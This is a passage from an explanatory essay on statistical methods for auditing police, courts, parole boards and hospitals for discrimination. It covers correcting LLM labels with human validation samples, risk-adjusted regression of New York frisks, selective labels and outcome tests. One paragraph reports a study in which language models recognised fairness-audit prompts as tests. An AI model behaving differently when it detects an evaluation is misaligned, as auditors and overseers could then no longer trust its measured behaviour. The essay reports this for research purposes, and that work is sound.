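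measured gap = true gap + (average error in group B − average error in group A)

In the example, the classifier overstates disrespect by 7 points in group B and 2.5 points in group A, which produces the false gap of 4.5 points. Machine labels are provably safe for every possible analysis only if they match the human labels in every case. For a single audit, equal average errors in the two groups would be enough, but the auditor cannot know whether the errors are equal without some human labels.

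### Correcting the rates

With a validation sample, the auditor can estimate the average error in each group and remove it:

corrected rate = (average machine label over all cases) + (average of human label minus machine label in the validation sample)

Here a label is 1 for a disrespectful encounter and 0 for a respectful one. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 encounters per group, and people label a random 400 from each. If both samples happen to be exactly typical, the calculation is:

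| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine's rate over all cases** | 12.5% | 17% |
| **Disrespectful encounters the machine missed, out of 400** | 8 | 8 |
| **Respectful encounters it wrongly flagged, out of 400** | 18 | 36 |
| **Average of human minus machine** | −2.5 points | −7 points |
| **Corrected rate** | 10% | 10% |

This correction removes the false gap. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its name and extended it to medians, regressions and other calculations. As they acknowledge, survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. The method requires no assumptions about how the machine works or how accurate it is.

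Real samples are never exactly typical, so the corrected rate has a margin of error. When the auditor has many more machine labels than human ones, it is roughly

1.96 × √(variance of the human-minus-machine difference / number of human labels)

The machine labels therefore improve precision only if this difference varies less than the human labels do. In group B it varies more, with a variance of 0.105 compared with 0.09 for the human labels, so the auditor would get a more precise rate from the human labels alone. For the gap between the groups, the correction uses ten thousand machine labels per group but narrows the margin of error only slightly, from about 4.2 points with the human labels alone to about 4.0.

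*PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness by adjusting how much the machine counts:

tuned rate = (average human label) + λ × (average machine label over all cases − average machine label in the validation sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the correction above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best values of λ in the example are about 0.62 for group A and 0.45 for group B. With 400 human labels per group, they cut the margin for the gap to 3.3 points, which would take about 640 per group without the machine labels. A margin of 2 points would take about 1,100 human labels per group with the tuned method and 1,700 without the machine labels.

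*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, even the tuned method helps only if the correlation between machine and human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. The threshold is 0.05 with 400 human labels and 0.2 with 27.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues developed a similar method, called design-based supervised learning. It gives every case a corrected label, or pseudo-outcome:

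pseudo-outcome = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here Y is the human label, and g is a prediction of Y from the machine's label and other facts about the case. R is 1 if a person labelled the case and 0 if not, and π is the case's chance of being chosen for human labelling. As in the New York study, each prediction comes from a model trained on other parts of the data.

In the example, people label 400 of 10,000 cases, so π is 0.04 and each labelled case counts 25 times. If g is 1 and the human label is 0, the pseudo-outcome is 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24. That value makes no sense for a single encounter, but the errors cancel out on average. The auditor can then use the pseudo-outcomes in a regression that also accounts for factors such as the neighbourhood and the reason for the stop. If g is the machine's label and every case has the same π, the average pseudo-outcome equals the corrected rate from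 the table.

In practice, the two methods differ mainly in how the auditor may choose cases for human labelling. The original version of prediction-powered inference assumes that every case has the same chance of selection, and that the machine's developers trained it on other data. Design-based supervised learning lets the chances differ, as long as the auditor knows them and none is zero. An auditor could have people label 20% of the flagged recordings and 2% of the rest, or take extra cases from a small minority group. Song and colleagues describe newer versions of prediction-powered inference that also allow unequal chances, so the two methods now largely overlap.

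Neither method can correct for a badly chosen sample, such as the recordings that the New York classifier ranked highest. The same problem arises if reviewers skip recordings with poor sound and officers are ruder in noisy places. Song and colleagues point out that even the human labels alone give a biased result when the chance of getting a human label depends on what that label would be.

Another mistake is to correct a model's results with the same human labels used to train it. Song and colleagues show with housing data that this makes confidence intervals too narrow, because the model's errors look smaller than they are. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that a validation sample can help the researcher choose a model and prompt as well as correct the result. But an auditor who tries dozens of prompts should use one set of human labels to choose the model and prompt and another to correct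 the result.

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets. In one task, a language model identified misinformation with 77.6% accuracy, and its estimate of the misinformation rate was off by 9 percentage points. Confidence intervals based on its labels almost never contained the true rate. After correction with 100 human labels, the intervals contained it 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. In a toxicity task, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, the correction removed a bias of 35 points, but the corrected estimate was hardly more precise than one from the human labels alone.

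Both methods correct totals and averages. They don't reveal which encounters were disrespectful, so neither gives grounds for disciplining a particular officer.

### Conclusions that depend on the model and prompt

Without a validation sample, an auditor may get a different answer just by rewording the instructions. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5-mini, label headlines as good or bad news for a company, using nine prompts with each model. They estimated how the labels related to the company's share price. The estimates varied in size, statistical significance and even direction.

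In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors in machine labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 language models repeat them with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether two groups of texts differ, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They then compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

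Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. When the human labels showed no difference, 26% of the tests using GPT-4o's labels still found one. When the human labels did show a difference, 32% of the tests missed it and 4% got its direction wrong. A dishonest researcher could distort the results much more by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one, and the researcher could reverse 68% of the real differences.

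The 31% overstates the problem somewhat, because it counts small changes that cross the 5% significance threshold as errors. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the machine labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong, although the evidence has hardly changed. Conclusions were least reliable near the threshold, but some clear results were also wrong. High accuracy was not enough to prevent errors, and high agreement among human labellers didn't predict reliable conclusions.

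Taking a vote among many models is a poor solution because the models are not independent. Choosing the prompts in advance and publishing the results from all of them still helps, because it makes it harder to pick a prompt that gives a convenient result. Correcting the estimates with the validation sample gives stronger protection. After correction, every model and prompt estimates the same quantity, so a poor choice mainly makes the estimate less precise.

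In tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections reduced false findings but missed many more real differences, with a miss rate up to 60 percentage points higher than when human and machine labels were simply pooled. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, at about 20%. By contrast, Ludwig and colleagues ran simulations with 5,000 bills, of which people had labelled 250, and found that corrected estimates were always more accurate on average than estimates from the human labels alone.

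One study counted verdicts on statistical significance, while the other measured the size of the error. Baumann and colleagues also covered more kinds of task and included some very weak models. In large samples, a well-tuned correction shouldn't do worse than human labels alone, so their results probably reflect small samples and poor machine labels. An auditor can check whether the correction helps by calculating the margin of error with and without the machine labels. If the machine labels hardly reduce it, the money is better spent on more human labels.

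A method that produces few false findings can still be a poor one. In the same study, random labels produced false findings only 8% of the time, but they missed 93% of the real differences. An oversight body checking a police department for discrimination should care about both kinds of error, because a method that rarely finds anything will clear almost any department, including one that discriminates.

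### When the human labels are biased

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. If it isn't, they replace the machine's bias with the human one:

corrected gap = true gap + (average human error in group B − average human error in group A)

Suppose officers are again disrespectful in 10% of encounters with each group, but the people labelling the sample overlook half of the disrespect towards group B. The corrected rates will be 10% and 5%, and the audit will wrongly report that officers treat group B better. A perfect classifier wouldn't help, because the correction would lower its accurate 10% for group B to 5%. The confidence interval would not reflect this mistake, since it covers only sampling error.

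Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate human labels. Baumann and colleagues excluded texts on which the labellers disagreed and treated the remaining labels as correct. These steps would not detect a bias that all the labellers share.

Judgements of disrespect also vary with the person making them. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) cites studies in which younger and minority labellers were more likely to call a text hate speech. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used ratings, from 1 to 5, of how offensive online comments were. Men gave an average of 1.77 and women 1.58, and the differences between age groups were larger. One comment that called women's studies "dumb" got a 5 from several people under 30 and a 1 from most people over 50.

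Mehrotra and colleagues argue that averaging such disagreement into one label discards information. They estimate a separate average for each group of raters, and collect more human ratings from the groups whose views the language model predicts worst. When GPT-5.2 was used on its own, the confidence intervals for the age groups' average ratings of offensiveness contained the right value only about 12% of the time, compared with 95% after correction. Collecting extra ratings from people over 50, the group the model predicted worst, improved the estimate for that group but made the estimates slightly worse on average, because the other groups then supplied fewer ratings.

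Auditors cannot easily predict whose views a model's labels will favour. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that model labels were closer to the views of majority groups in some datasets and minority groups in others, though the differences were small. The choice of model, the prompt and the difficulty of the task mattered more.

An auditor of a police department has to decide whose judgment of respect to use. Ratings from retired officers and from residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods may produce different rates of disrespect, and the auditor should report both. Ludwig and colleagues object to avoiding this choice by defining disrespect as whatever a language model flags, because the researcher would then be studying the model's output instead of the concept, and the answer could change with the next model.

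Even when groups of raters agree with each other, they may judge the same words differently depending on who heard them. The Oakland study guarded against this by not telling raters the driver's race. Where a transcript gives race away, the auditor can test the raters much as researchers test employers in a correspondence study, by giving them identical transcripts of an officer's words, randomly stating that the driver was Black or white, and comparing the ratings. A difference would show that the human labels need repair before anyone uses them to correct a machine.

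## Can a predictive model show that decision-makers treat similar people differently?

Some decisions have outcomes that nobody needs to rate, such as whether a frisk turns up a weapon or whether a released defendant returns to court. An auditor can train a model to predict such an outcome, then check whether officials treat people with the same predicted risk alike. If officers frisk 60% of Black pedestrians who have a 2% chance of carrying a weapon, but only 45% of white pedestrians with the same chance, the risk of a weapon can't explain the gap.

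In New York, this method found racial gaps in frisks about four times as large as those from an ordinary regression. Its two main weaknesses are that auditors usually see the outcome for only some people, and that an outcome such as an arrest may itself reflect discrimination.

### When controls hide discrimination

Researchers often run what they call a "kitchen sink" regression, which controls for everything on record, to avoid mistaking a difference in qualifications for discrimination. Jung and colleagues use the facts of *Griggs v. Duke Power* to explain how this can hide real discrimination.

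In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which drastically cut the number of Black employees who were eligible. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with performance on the job. Here is an invented version with round numbers:

| | White employees | Black employees |
|---|---|---|
| **Have a diploma** | 60% | 20% |
| **Promoted, among those with a diploma** | 50% | 50% |
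| **Promoted, among those without** | 0% | 0% |
| **Promoted overall** | 30% | 10% |

A regression that controls for diplomas compares employees with the same schooling, so it finds no racial gap. But the diploma rule is the practice being challenged, and it causes the 20-point gap. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls the error of controlling for such a factor included-variable bias.

Controlling for a variable can also hide intentional discrimination. An earlier version of the paper, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. A regression that controlled for neighbourhood would make those lenders look unbiased, even though they used neighbourhood to discriminate.

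Most control variables are harder to classify than Duke Power's diploma. An American's ZIP code is closely related to their race, but it may also contain legitimate information about things like the value of a house. Ayres proposed including such variables and capping their influence at a justifiable level. The auditor would then have to defend a separate cap for each one.

### Risk-adjusted regression

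Jung and colleagues replace the list of controls with a single number, the person's risk. For frisks, this is

R = P(W = 1 | X)

where W is 1 if the person has a weapon and X is what the officer knew before deciding whether to frisk. A second model then relates the decisions to risk and race alone:

chance of a frisk = β(group) + β(risk) × R

The measure of disparate impact is the difference between two groups' coefficients:

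d = β(Black) − β(white)

If d is 0.10, officers frisk Black pedestrians 10 percentage points more often than white pedestrians who are equally likely to be armed. The calculation can still use every recorded fact, but only to the extent that it helps predict weapons. In the Duke Power example, a diploma that didn't predict job performance would not affect the calculation, and the 20-point gap would remain if the two groups were equally good at the job.

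The first model may use race, even in a test for discrimination, because leaving out a trait that predicts the outcome makes the risk estimates wrong. Women, for example, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignored sex would overstate women's risk. Jung and colleagues also repeated their New York analysis without race in the risk model.

### Two million stops in New York

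The data cover 2.2 million pedestrian stops between 2008 and 2011. After each stop, officers filled in a form with the time, the place, the suspected crime and tick-box reasons such as "furtive movements" or "suspicious bulge". The law allows a frisk, a pat-down of the outer clothing, if the officer believes the person has a weapon. Officers found a weapon in 1.7% of frisks.

Jung and colleagues trained the risk model on people officers frisked in 2008 and 2009. They then used it to estimate the risk of everyone officers stopped in 2010 and 2011, including those they did not frisk.

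Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. These rates were 13 and 14 points higher than the rate for white people. With every recorded fact held constant, the gaps shrank to between 3 and 4 points, but among people at equal risk they were about 15 points.

The arithmetic of the second model explains why adjusting for risk can widen a gap:

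d = raw gap + β(risk) × (average risk of white people − average risk of Black people)

The white people officers stopped were more likely on average to be armed, so the last term is positive. For Black pedestrians, it adds about 2 points to a raw gap of 13 points.

The racial gap in frisk rates is small after controlling for every available variable because officers often relied on reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Controlling for those reasons treats them as legitimate grounds for a frisk. Officers also filled in the forms afterwards, so some may have decided to frisk before they had a reason and ticked one later.

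The two regressions are relevant to different legal questions. A gap of 3 or 4 points between people with the same recorded facts suggests disparate treatment, which was the issue in *Floyd*. The 15-point gap measures disparate impact, which the Equal Protection Clause doesn't cover, so the plaintiffs would not have won *Floyd* on that evidence alone.

Part of the gap could come from geography, if officers frisk more readily in precincts where more Black people live. But the earlier version of the paper reports that the disparities persist after allowing for different policies in different places. The data also leave out unreported stops.

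### How wrong could the risk estimates be?

Officers see things that never reach the form, so the estimated risks are not the true ones. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest and largest values of d that are possible if the average error is no more than ε:

average of |estimated risk − true risk| ≤ ε

To choose a realistic ε, they deleted 20 of the form's tick boxes, including "fits description" and "changing direction at sight of officer", and re-estimated everyone's risk. The estimates changed by 0.7 percentage points on average, which is a lot when only 1.7% of frisks find a weapon. Even with errors that large, the gaps would be at least 7.5 points.

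This is fairly strong evidence, though it assumes that what officers saw but didn't record matters no more than those 20 boxes. The boxes are a sensible benchmark because they contain the legal grounds for the stop. An officer who had a better reason for a frisk than any of them also had a strong incentive to write it down.

Officers hardly responded to risk. They frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people, and Jung and colleagues argue that officers could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks. It is unclear whether disparate impact law requires officials to adopt a more efficient policy when one exists.

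A single value of d can also conceal a disagreement between its parts. Low-risk Hispanic pedestrians were frisked more often than low-risk Black ones, while at high risk the order reversed. Suppose the rates were as follows:

| | Black pedestrians frisked | Hispanic pedestrians frisked |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | 45% | 50% |
| **High risk** | 70% | 60% |

If most of the Black pedestrians were high-risk and most of the Hispanic pedestrians were low-risk, the majority of each group could correctly complain that officers frisked them more often than equally risky members of the other group. The auditor's choice of how to weight the two risk levels would then determine which group suffers the disparate impact, and the courts have not said how to choose those weights. The comparison with white pedestrians avoids this problem because the gap is in the same direction at every risk level.

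### Outcomes that nobody saw

Nobody knows how many of the people officers didn't frisk had weapons. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same problem in bail decisions, where we can see whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them. Officials' decisions determine whose outcomes are known, so those people are not a random sample.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Sixty come to court with relatives and 40 come alone, which the judge can see but the database doesn't record. If released, 10% of those with relatives and 30% of those alone would miss their court date. The judge releases the 60 and jails the 40. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for all 100, so the judge appears to have jailed 40 people who were no riskier than the 60 released. If Black defendants more often come alone, the audit will also report that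 the judge jails them more often at equal risk.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju et al., 2018) uses differences between judges to avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts assign bail cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Say that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 and strict judges release 80. The auditor starts with the lenient judges' 90, whose outcomes are all known, and has the model choose the 10 riskiest to jail. The auditor then compares the remaining 80 with the strict judges' 80. If fewer of the model's 80 committed crimes, the strict judges picked the wrong people to jail.

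In one simulation, following the model's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. These figures measure how badly judges rank defendants by risk, not how much they discriminate, since a judge can misjudge risk equally for everyone.

According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

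### Measuring the racial gap in bail

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the random assignment of judges to study race directly. The only missing quantity it needed for each race was the share of defendants of that race who would misbehave if all of them were released.

Researchers can use differences between judges to estimate the average risk of all defendants, including those who were detained. Suppose that 20% of released defendants misbehave when judges release 70% of defendants, 23% when judges release 80%, and 26% when judges release 90%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an average risk of 29%. This estimate is more reliable when some judges already release nearly everyone.

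The auditor can now work out how judges treated people who would have behaved the same way. At a release rate of 80%, released defendants who misbehave make up 0.80 × 23% = 18.4% of all defendants. The rates are then

release rate of those who would misbehave = 18.4 / 29 = 63%

release rate of those who would not = (80 − 18.4) / 71 = 87%

Estimating average misconduct risk separately for Black and white defendants shows whether judges release one group more often than the other when their conduct would be the same. This method needs only averages, but it works only where many officials share a randomly assigned caseload. Risk-adjusted regression instead compares people with equal predicted risk, so it needs a good prediction for each person.

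By this measure, two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City was due to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions, and the rest was due to differences in risk. Arnold and colleagues point out that their measure includes indirect discrimination through seemingly neutral characteristics, which a correspondence study misses because it changes only the signal of race.

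### The people whom the parole board refused

Differences in leniency between commissioners are less useful for studying parole. If the most lenient commissioner releases 40% of candidates, researchers can't observe how the other 60% would have behaved if released. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, also didn't know which commissioners had decided which cases. But New York eventually releases many of the people its parole board has refused, because their sentences run out, and researchers can then observe how they behave.

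A 2011 law required the board to focus its decisions on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending. Laqueur and Copus trained a model on 4,168 men released on parole between 2012 and 2015, using 91 facts about each man to predict whether police would arrest him within three years, either for any offence or for a violent felony. For arrests of any kind, the model 79% of the time gave a man who was later arrested a higher risk score than a man who wasn't.

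They checked for selective labels in three ways:

- **Second hearings.** If the board had refused people because of damning facts missing from the data, it should have refused them again. A model of the board's own decisions gave 3,642 refused men an average 20% chance of parole. At their next hearing, 24% got it.
- **Expired sentences.** The model was accurate about arrests in general for 6,784 men whom the board had refused and the prisons later released. It predicted violent arrests for 9% of them, and the true figure was 11.7%.
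- **A more lenient year.** In 2017 the board released 31% of candidates, up from about 20%. The model predicted that police would arrest 15% of those released within a year, and they arrested 17.6%. If the whole excess came from men whom the board would previously have refused, that group's risk was about 50% higher than predicted.

So the refused men were somewhat riskier than their files suggested. To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus also doubled every refused man's predicted risk and reran the calculations. Even then, the board could have released 49% of candidates in 2015 instead of 20% without raising the arrest rate. With the risks as predicted, it could have released 80%.

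The second check is the most persuasive because it uses the conduct of men whom the board had turned down. Their last hearing was typically only nine months before release, so they hadn't had long to change. But a sentence of 15 years to life has no end date, so the check leaves out the prisoners over whom the board has the most power, many of them convicted of murder.

Among parolees convicted of second-degree murder, about 1% were arrested for a violent felony after release, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. A parole board that keeps more murderers in prison may be trying to punish the crime or avoid bad headlines rather than protect the public. The law still allows the board to weigh factors besides risk, so refusing parole to someone with a low predicted risk isn't necessarily a mistake.

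That also limits the study's findings about race. Laqueur and Copus estimate that the board could have eliminated the racial gap in release rates and still increased releases by almost as much, with no rise in arrests. The gap was therefore not necessary for public safety. But this doesn't show that commissioners refused Black candidates because they were Black, or that they treated equally risky candidates of different races differently. To test the second claim, an auditor would have to compare decisions about equally risky candidates, then decide whether the seriousness of the original crime can justify any remaining gap.

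### Judging decisions by their success rate

The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test, which doesn't require estimating anyone's risk. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard, it lends only to the safest of them, so its Black borrowers should repay more often than its white ones. In policing, a lower success rate for searches of one group suggests that officers search that group on weaker suspicion. The test is appealing because the auditor needs no control variables.

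A test that compares groups' success rates can still give the wrong answer, because discrimination depends on the standard applied to borderline cases, while a success rate averages over everyone who passed. In the 2018 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues imagine white loan applicants with either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants with either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends to anyone above 90% applies the same standard to everyone. But its white borrowers repay 95% of the time and its Black borrowers 99%, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination against Black applicants. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

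The test can also miss a real double standard, as in this invented example of traffic searches:

| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of carrying drugs at which officers search** | 10% | 5% |
| **Drivers searched** | All have a 10% chance | Half have a 5% chance, half 15% |
| **Searches that find drugs** | 10% | 10% |

The success rates match, although officers search Black drivers on half as much suspicion.

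*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) proposes estimating each group's threshold and its spread of risk together. Applied to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, this "threshold test" indicated that infra-marginality could make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice. According to the 2018 paper, which shares two of its authors, the threshold test's answer depends partly on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, and few practitioners would know how to run it. Laqueur and Copus had a more basic reason not to use the test on the parole board. Estimating an institution's risk threshold makes little sense if the institution isn't deciding by risk.

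A simpler fix, the "robust outcome test" in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025), combines success rates with decision rates. It suggests discrimination only if both rates differ between groups in the direction that a double standard would produce. For searches, that means officers search one group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. If officers applied the same threshold to both groups, they would search the group with more people above it more often, and those searches would normally also succeed more often.

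"Normally" means that the share of one group relative to the other must never fall as risk increases. The lending example can violate this condition. If 60% of white applicants are good risks and only 40% of Black applicants are, the fair bank approves fewer Black applicants and gets a higher repayment rate from them, so the robust test also wrongly indicates discrimination.

The choice of test can change which group appears to face discrimination. In data on police stops in California, the standard outcome test indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies, while the robust test consistently indicated discrimination against racial minorities. Infra-marginality is a good reason to trust the robust test more, though the standard test's result isn't wrong just because it is surprising.

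Even a sound outcome test detects only one kind of discrimination. Suppose a judge correctly believes that one group has a higher average risk, uses group membership to predict each defendant's conduct, and applies the same risk threshold to everyone. The borderline defendants in both groups then have the same risk, so the test finds no discrimination. Using group membership this way is still disparate treatment, even though the judge's belief is accurate. Arnold and colleagues warn for this reason, in the 2020 version of their paper, that outcome tests can't rule out every violation of American discrimination law.

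### When the outcome is biased

All these methods treat the recorded outcome as the truth. An arrest, however, depends on the police as well as on the person arrested:

chance of arrest = chance of offending × chance that police arrest an offender

Suppose 20% of both white and Black parolees reoffend, but police arrest half of the white reoffenders and three quarters of the Black ones. Then 10% of white parolees and 15% of Black parolees are arrested. A model trained on arrests will rate Black candidates as riskier, so a parole board that releases fewer of them will appear to be responding to risk.

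Laqueur and Copus reduced this problem by looking separately at violent felonies. Police have wide discretion over drug possession arrests, but studies that compare arrests with surveys of crime victims suggest that the racial gap in violent arrests reflects a gap in offending. They also included race among the predictors. If police arrest Black people more readily, a long arrest record is weaker evidence of a Black candidate's conduct, and a model that includes race can adjust for that. This corrects for bias in the records used as inputs, but not in the outcome the model is trained to predict.

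Whether a frisk finds a weapon is a better outcome to measure, because an officer's attitude has little effect on whether someone is carrying a gun. Spending is often a worse one. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm for allocating health resources, in which using health costs as the measure could put Black patients at a disadvantage. If hospitals spend less on Black patients who are just as ill as other patients, a model that predicts spending will underestimate how much care they need.

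### A better yardstick for knee pain

The same article's main case comes from a 2021 study in which Emma Pierson and colleagues used a model to test the measure of need that doctors relied on.

Black patients with arthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients. Radiologists grade the damage on X-rays with the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. The difference in pain is almost as large among patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade doesn't capture. Doctors who conclude that it comes from outside the knee could offer something other than surgery.

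Pierson and colleagues trained their model to predict patients' reported pain from X-rays alone, rather than to reproduce the radiologists' grades, which would have taught it their mistakes too. They trained and tuned it on 25,049 images from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients.

| | Racial gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| **No adjustment** | 10.6 points | – |
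| **Patients with the same radiologists' grade** | 9.7 points | 9% |
| **Patients with the same score from the model** | 6.1 points | 43% |

The model's scores predicted pain within each racial group, so it had learned more than to recognise signs of race in the X-rays and predict more pain for Black patients. As a stricter check, the team retrained the model without any Black patients, so it could not learn that being Black went with more pain. It still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Models trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. Some of that further improvement probably comes from kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, though cues to race could also contribute.

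Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The model accounts for 16% of the variation in pain between knees and the grade for 10%. The researchers couldn't say which features of the knee the model was using. More than half of the racial gap remains unexplained, and factors outside the knee may well cause much of it.

The choice of severity measure could still affect who gets an operation. Among Black patients, 11% of knees had both severe pain and a grade high enough to make them likely candidates for knee replacement. When the team replaced the grade with the model's score, while classing the same total number of knees as severe, the figure was 22%. An auditor who compared surgery rates only among patients with the same grade could have found that surgeons treated everyone alike, and missed the patients whose damage wasn't reflected in the grade.

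## Which tests separate a finding about an institution from an artifact of the model?

The knee study's conclusion depended on whether the radiologists' grade captured the damage in every patient's knee equally well. Auditors of institutions face the same problem, because they can't observe an officer's respect or a judge's prejudice directly. They have to infer these qualities from something on record, such as the words in a transcript. Social scientists call an unobservable quality like this a construct, and a score has construct validity if it measures the construct it is named after.

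No single test can separate a finding about an institution from an artifact of the model. Most available tests can only show that a score is wrong. Linking a score to how an institution treats people requires evidence from outside the text, ideally from a field experiment.

### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to computer systems, starting with reliability, which means that the same input gives the same result at different times. One formula for rating teachers gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is more likely to be a fault in the formula than a change in his teaching. Ludwig and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o's results for the same prompt also changed from month to month, although OpenAI had announced no change to the model. An auditor is safer using a downloaded model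 whose weights stay fixed.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. One check, called convergent validity, is whether the score agrees with other measures of the same construct. For example, if a classifier rates an officer as disrespectful, that officer should also receive more complaints. The other measures must be independent of the score. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a program that predicts reoffending from arrests would probably agree with other programs that do the same, and all of them would wrongly treat arrests as crimes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade text, which are not independent of each other either.

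A score has discriminant validity if it does not track things it should be unrelated to, such as the sound quality of a recording. This is harder to judge when the score and the other factor are partly related. Officers may really be ruder in noisy places, for example, so some correlation with noise is acceptable. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that a common method of checking discriminant validity has no principled threshold for how much correlation is too much. An auditor should therefore choose a limit before seeing the results.

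A valid score should also predict differences that weren't used to calculate it, as the judges' gender slant predicted their votes. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is "always a matter of degree", so an auditor should report how a score did on each check instead of calling it valid.

### Threats carried over from audit studies

The main threats to an audit study have counterparts in AI audits, but the comparison breaks down at a different point each time.

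A name can affect an employer's decision or an embedding's score for reasons besides race. The employer may think the applicant is poor, and the embedding may score the name as unpleasant because it is rare. An employer who acts on that guess has still treated the applicant worse, whereas a rare name can get a bad score without any mistreatment. Rarity is easier to account for, because an auditor can count how often a name appears but can't see what an employer infers from it.

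A model may recognise an invented prompt as a test, just as an employer may recognise an invented applicant. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine. In some, the candidates were identical except for their names. When asked afterwards what such a request had been for, the models identified a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked these candidates as equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings don't by themselves show that the models were hiding a preference.

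Making an invented applicant more convincing gives better evidence about the employer, because the employer makes the decision. When a model makes the decision instead, a more convincing prompt improves only the evidence about the model.

Unequal label error can mislead an audit in much the same way as unequal variance. Suppose a classifier scores recordings for disrespect and flags those more than one unit above the average. If poor transcripts make group B's scores 25% more spread out than group A's, it will flag 21.2% of group B's recordings and 15.9% of group A's, even if officers spoke to both groups alike. These are the same figures as for the employer with a high threshold. Neumark had to assume that a qualification counts equally for both groups to estimate how uncertain employers were about each. A classifier's errors are easier to study because people can label a random sample of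 recordings from each group.

### What each test can and cannot do

| Test | What the auditor does | Artifact it can expose | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shuffled text** | Puts the words in random order and recalculates the score | A score that comes from word frequency | Errors that arise only in meaningful text |
| **Permuted labels** | Reassigns the group labels at random many times | A gap due to chance | A model that makes more errors for one group |
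| **Planted difference** | Changes some texts by a known amount | A test too weak to find a real gap | Gaps smaller than the planted one |
| **Frequency control** | Makes the groups' names equally common | Rare names that score as unpleasant | Differences in topic |
| **Several models and prompts** | Repeats the audit and reports every result | A finding that depends on one model or wording | A bias that all the models share |
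| **Matched pre-trained and post-trained models** | Gives both versions the same test | A bias that post-training added | A bias from the pre-training text |
| **Training on the institution's text alone** | Trains a model on nothing else | Associations from other people's writing | Frequency effects, and conduct that differs from the writing |
| **Training on dated text** | Uses only text from before a cutoff date | Later knowledge and attitudes | Gaps in the surviving record |
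| **Human labels by group** | Has people label random cases from each group | Errors that are more common for one group | A bias that the labellers share |
| **Outside criterion** | Compares the score with a field experiment or records of conduct | A score unrelated to conduct | A score that predicts conduct for the wrong reason |

Permuting the labels is the easiest of these tests to trust too much, because it shows only that the scores are related to the groups, not why. Suppose a classifier mistakes group B's dialect for conflict. When the auditor reassigns the group labels at random, the misread recordings spread evenly over both groups and the gap disappears. The observed gap then looks highly significant, even though it comes entirely from the classifier.

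### Placebos and planted differences

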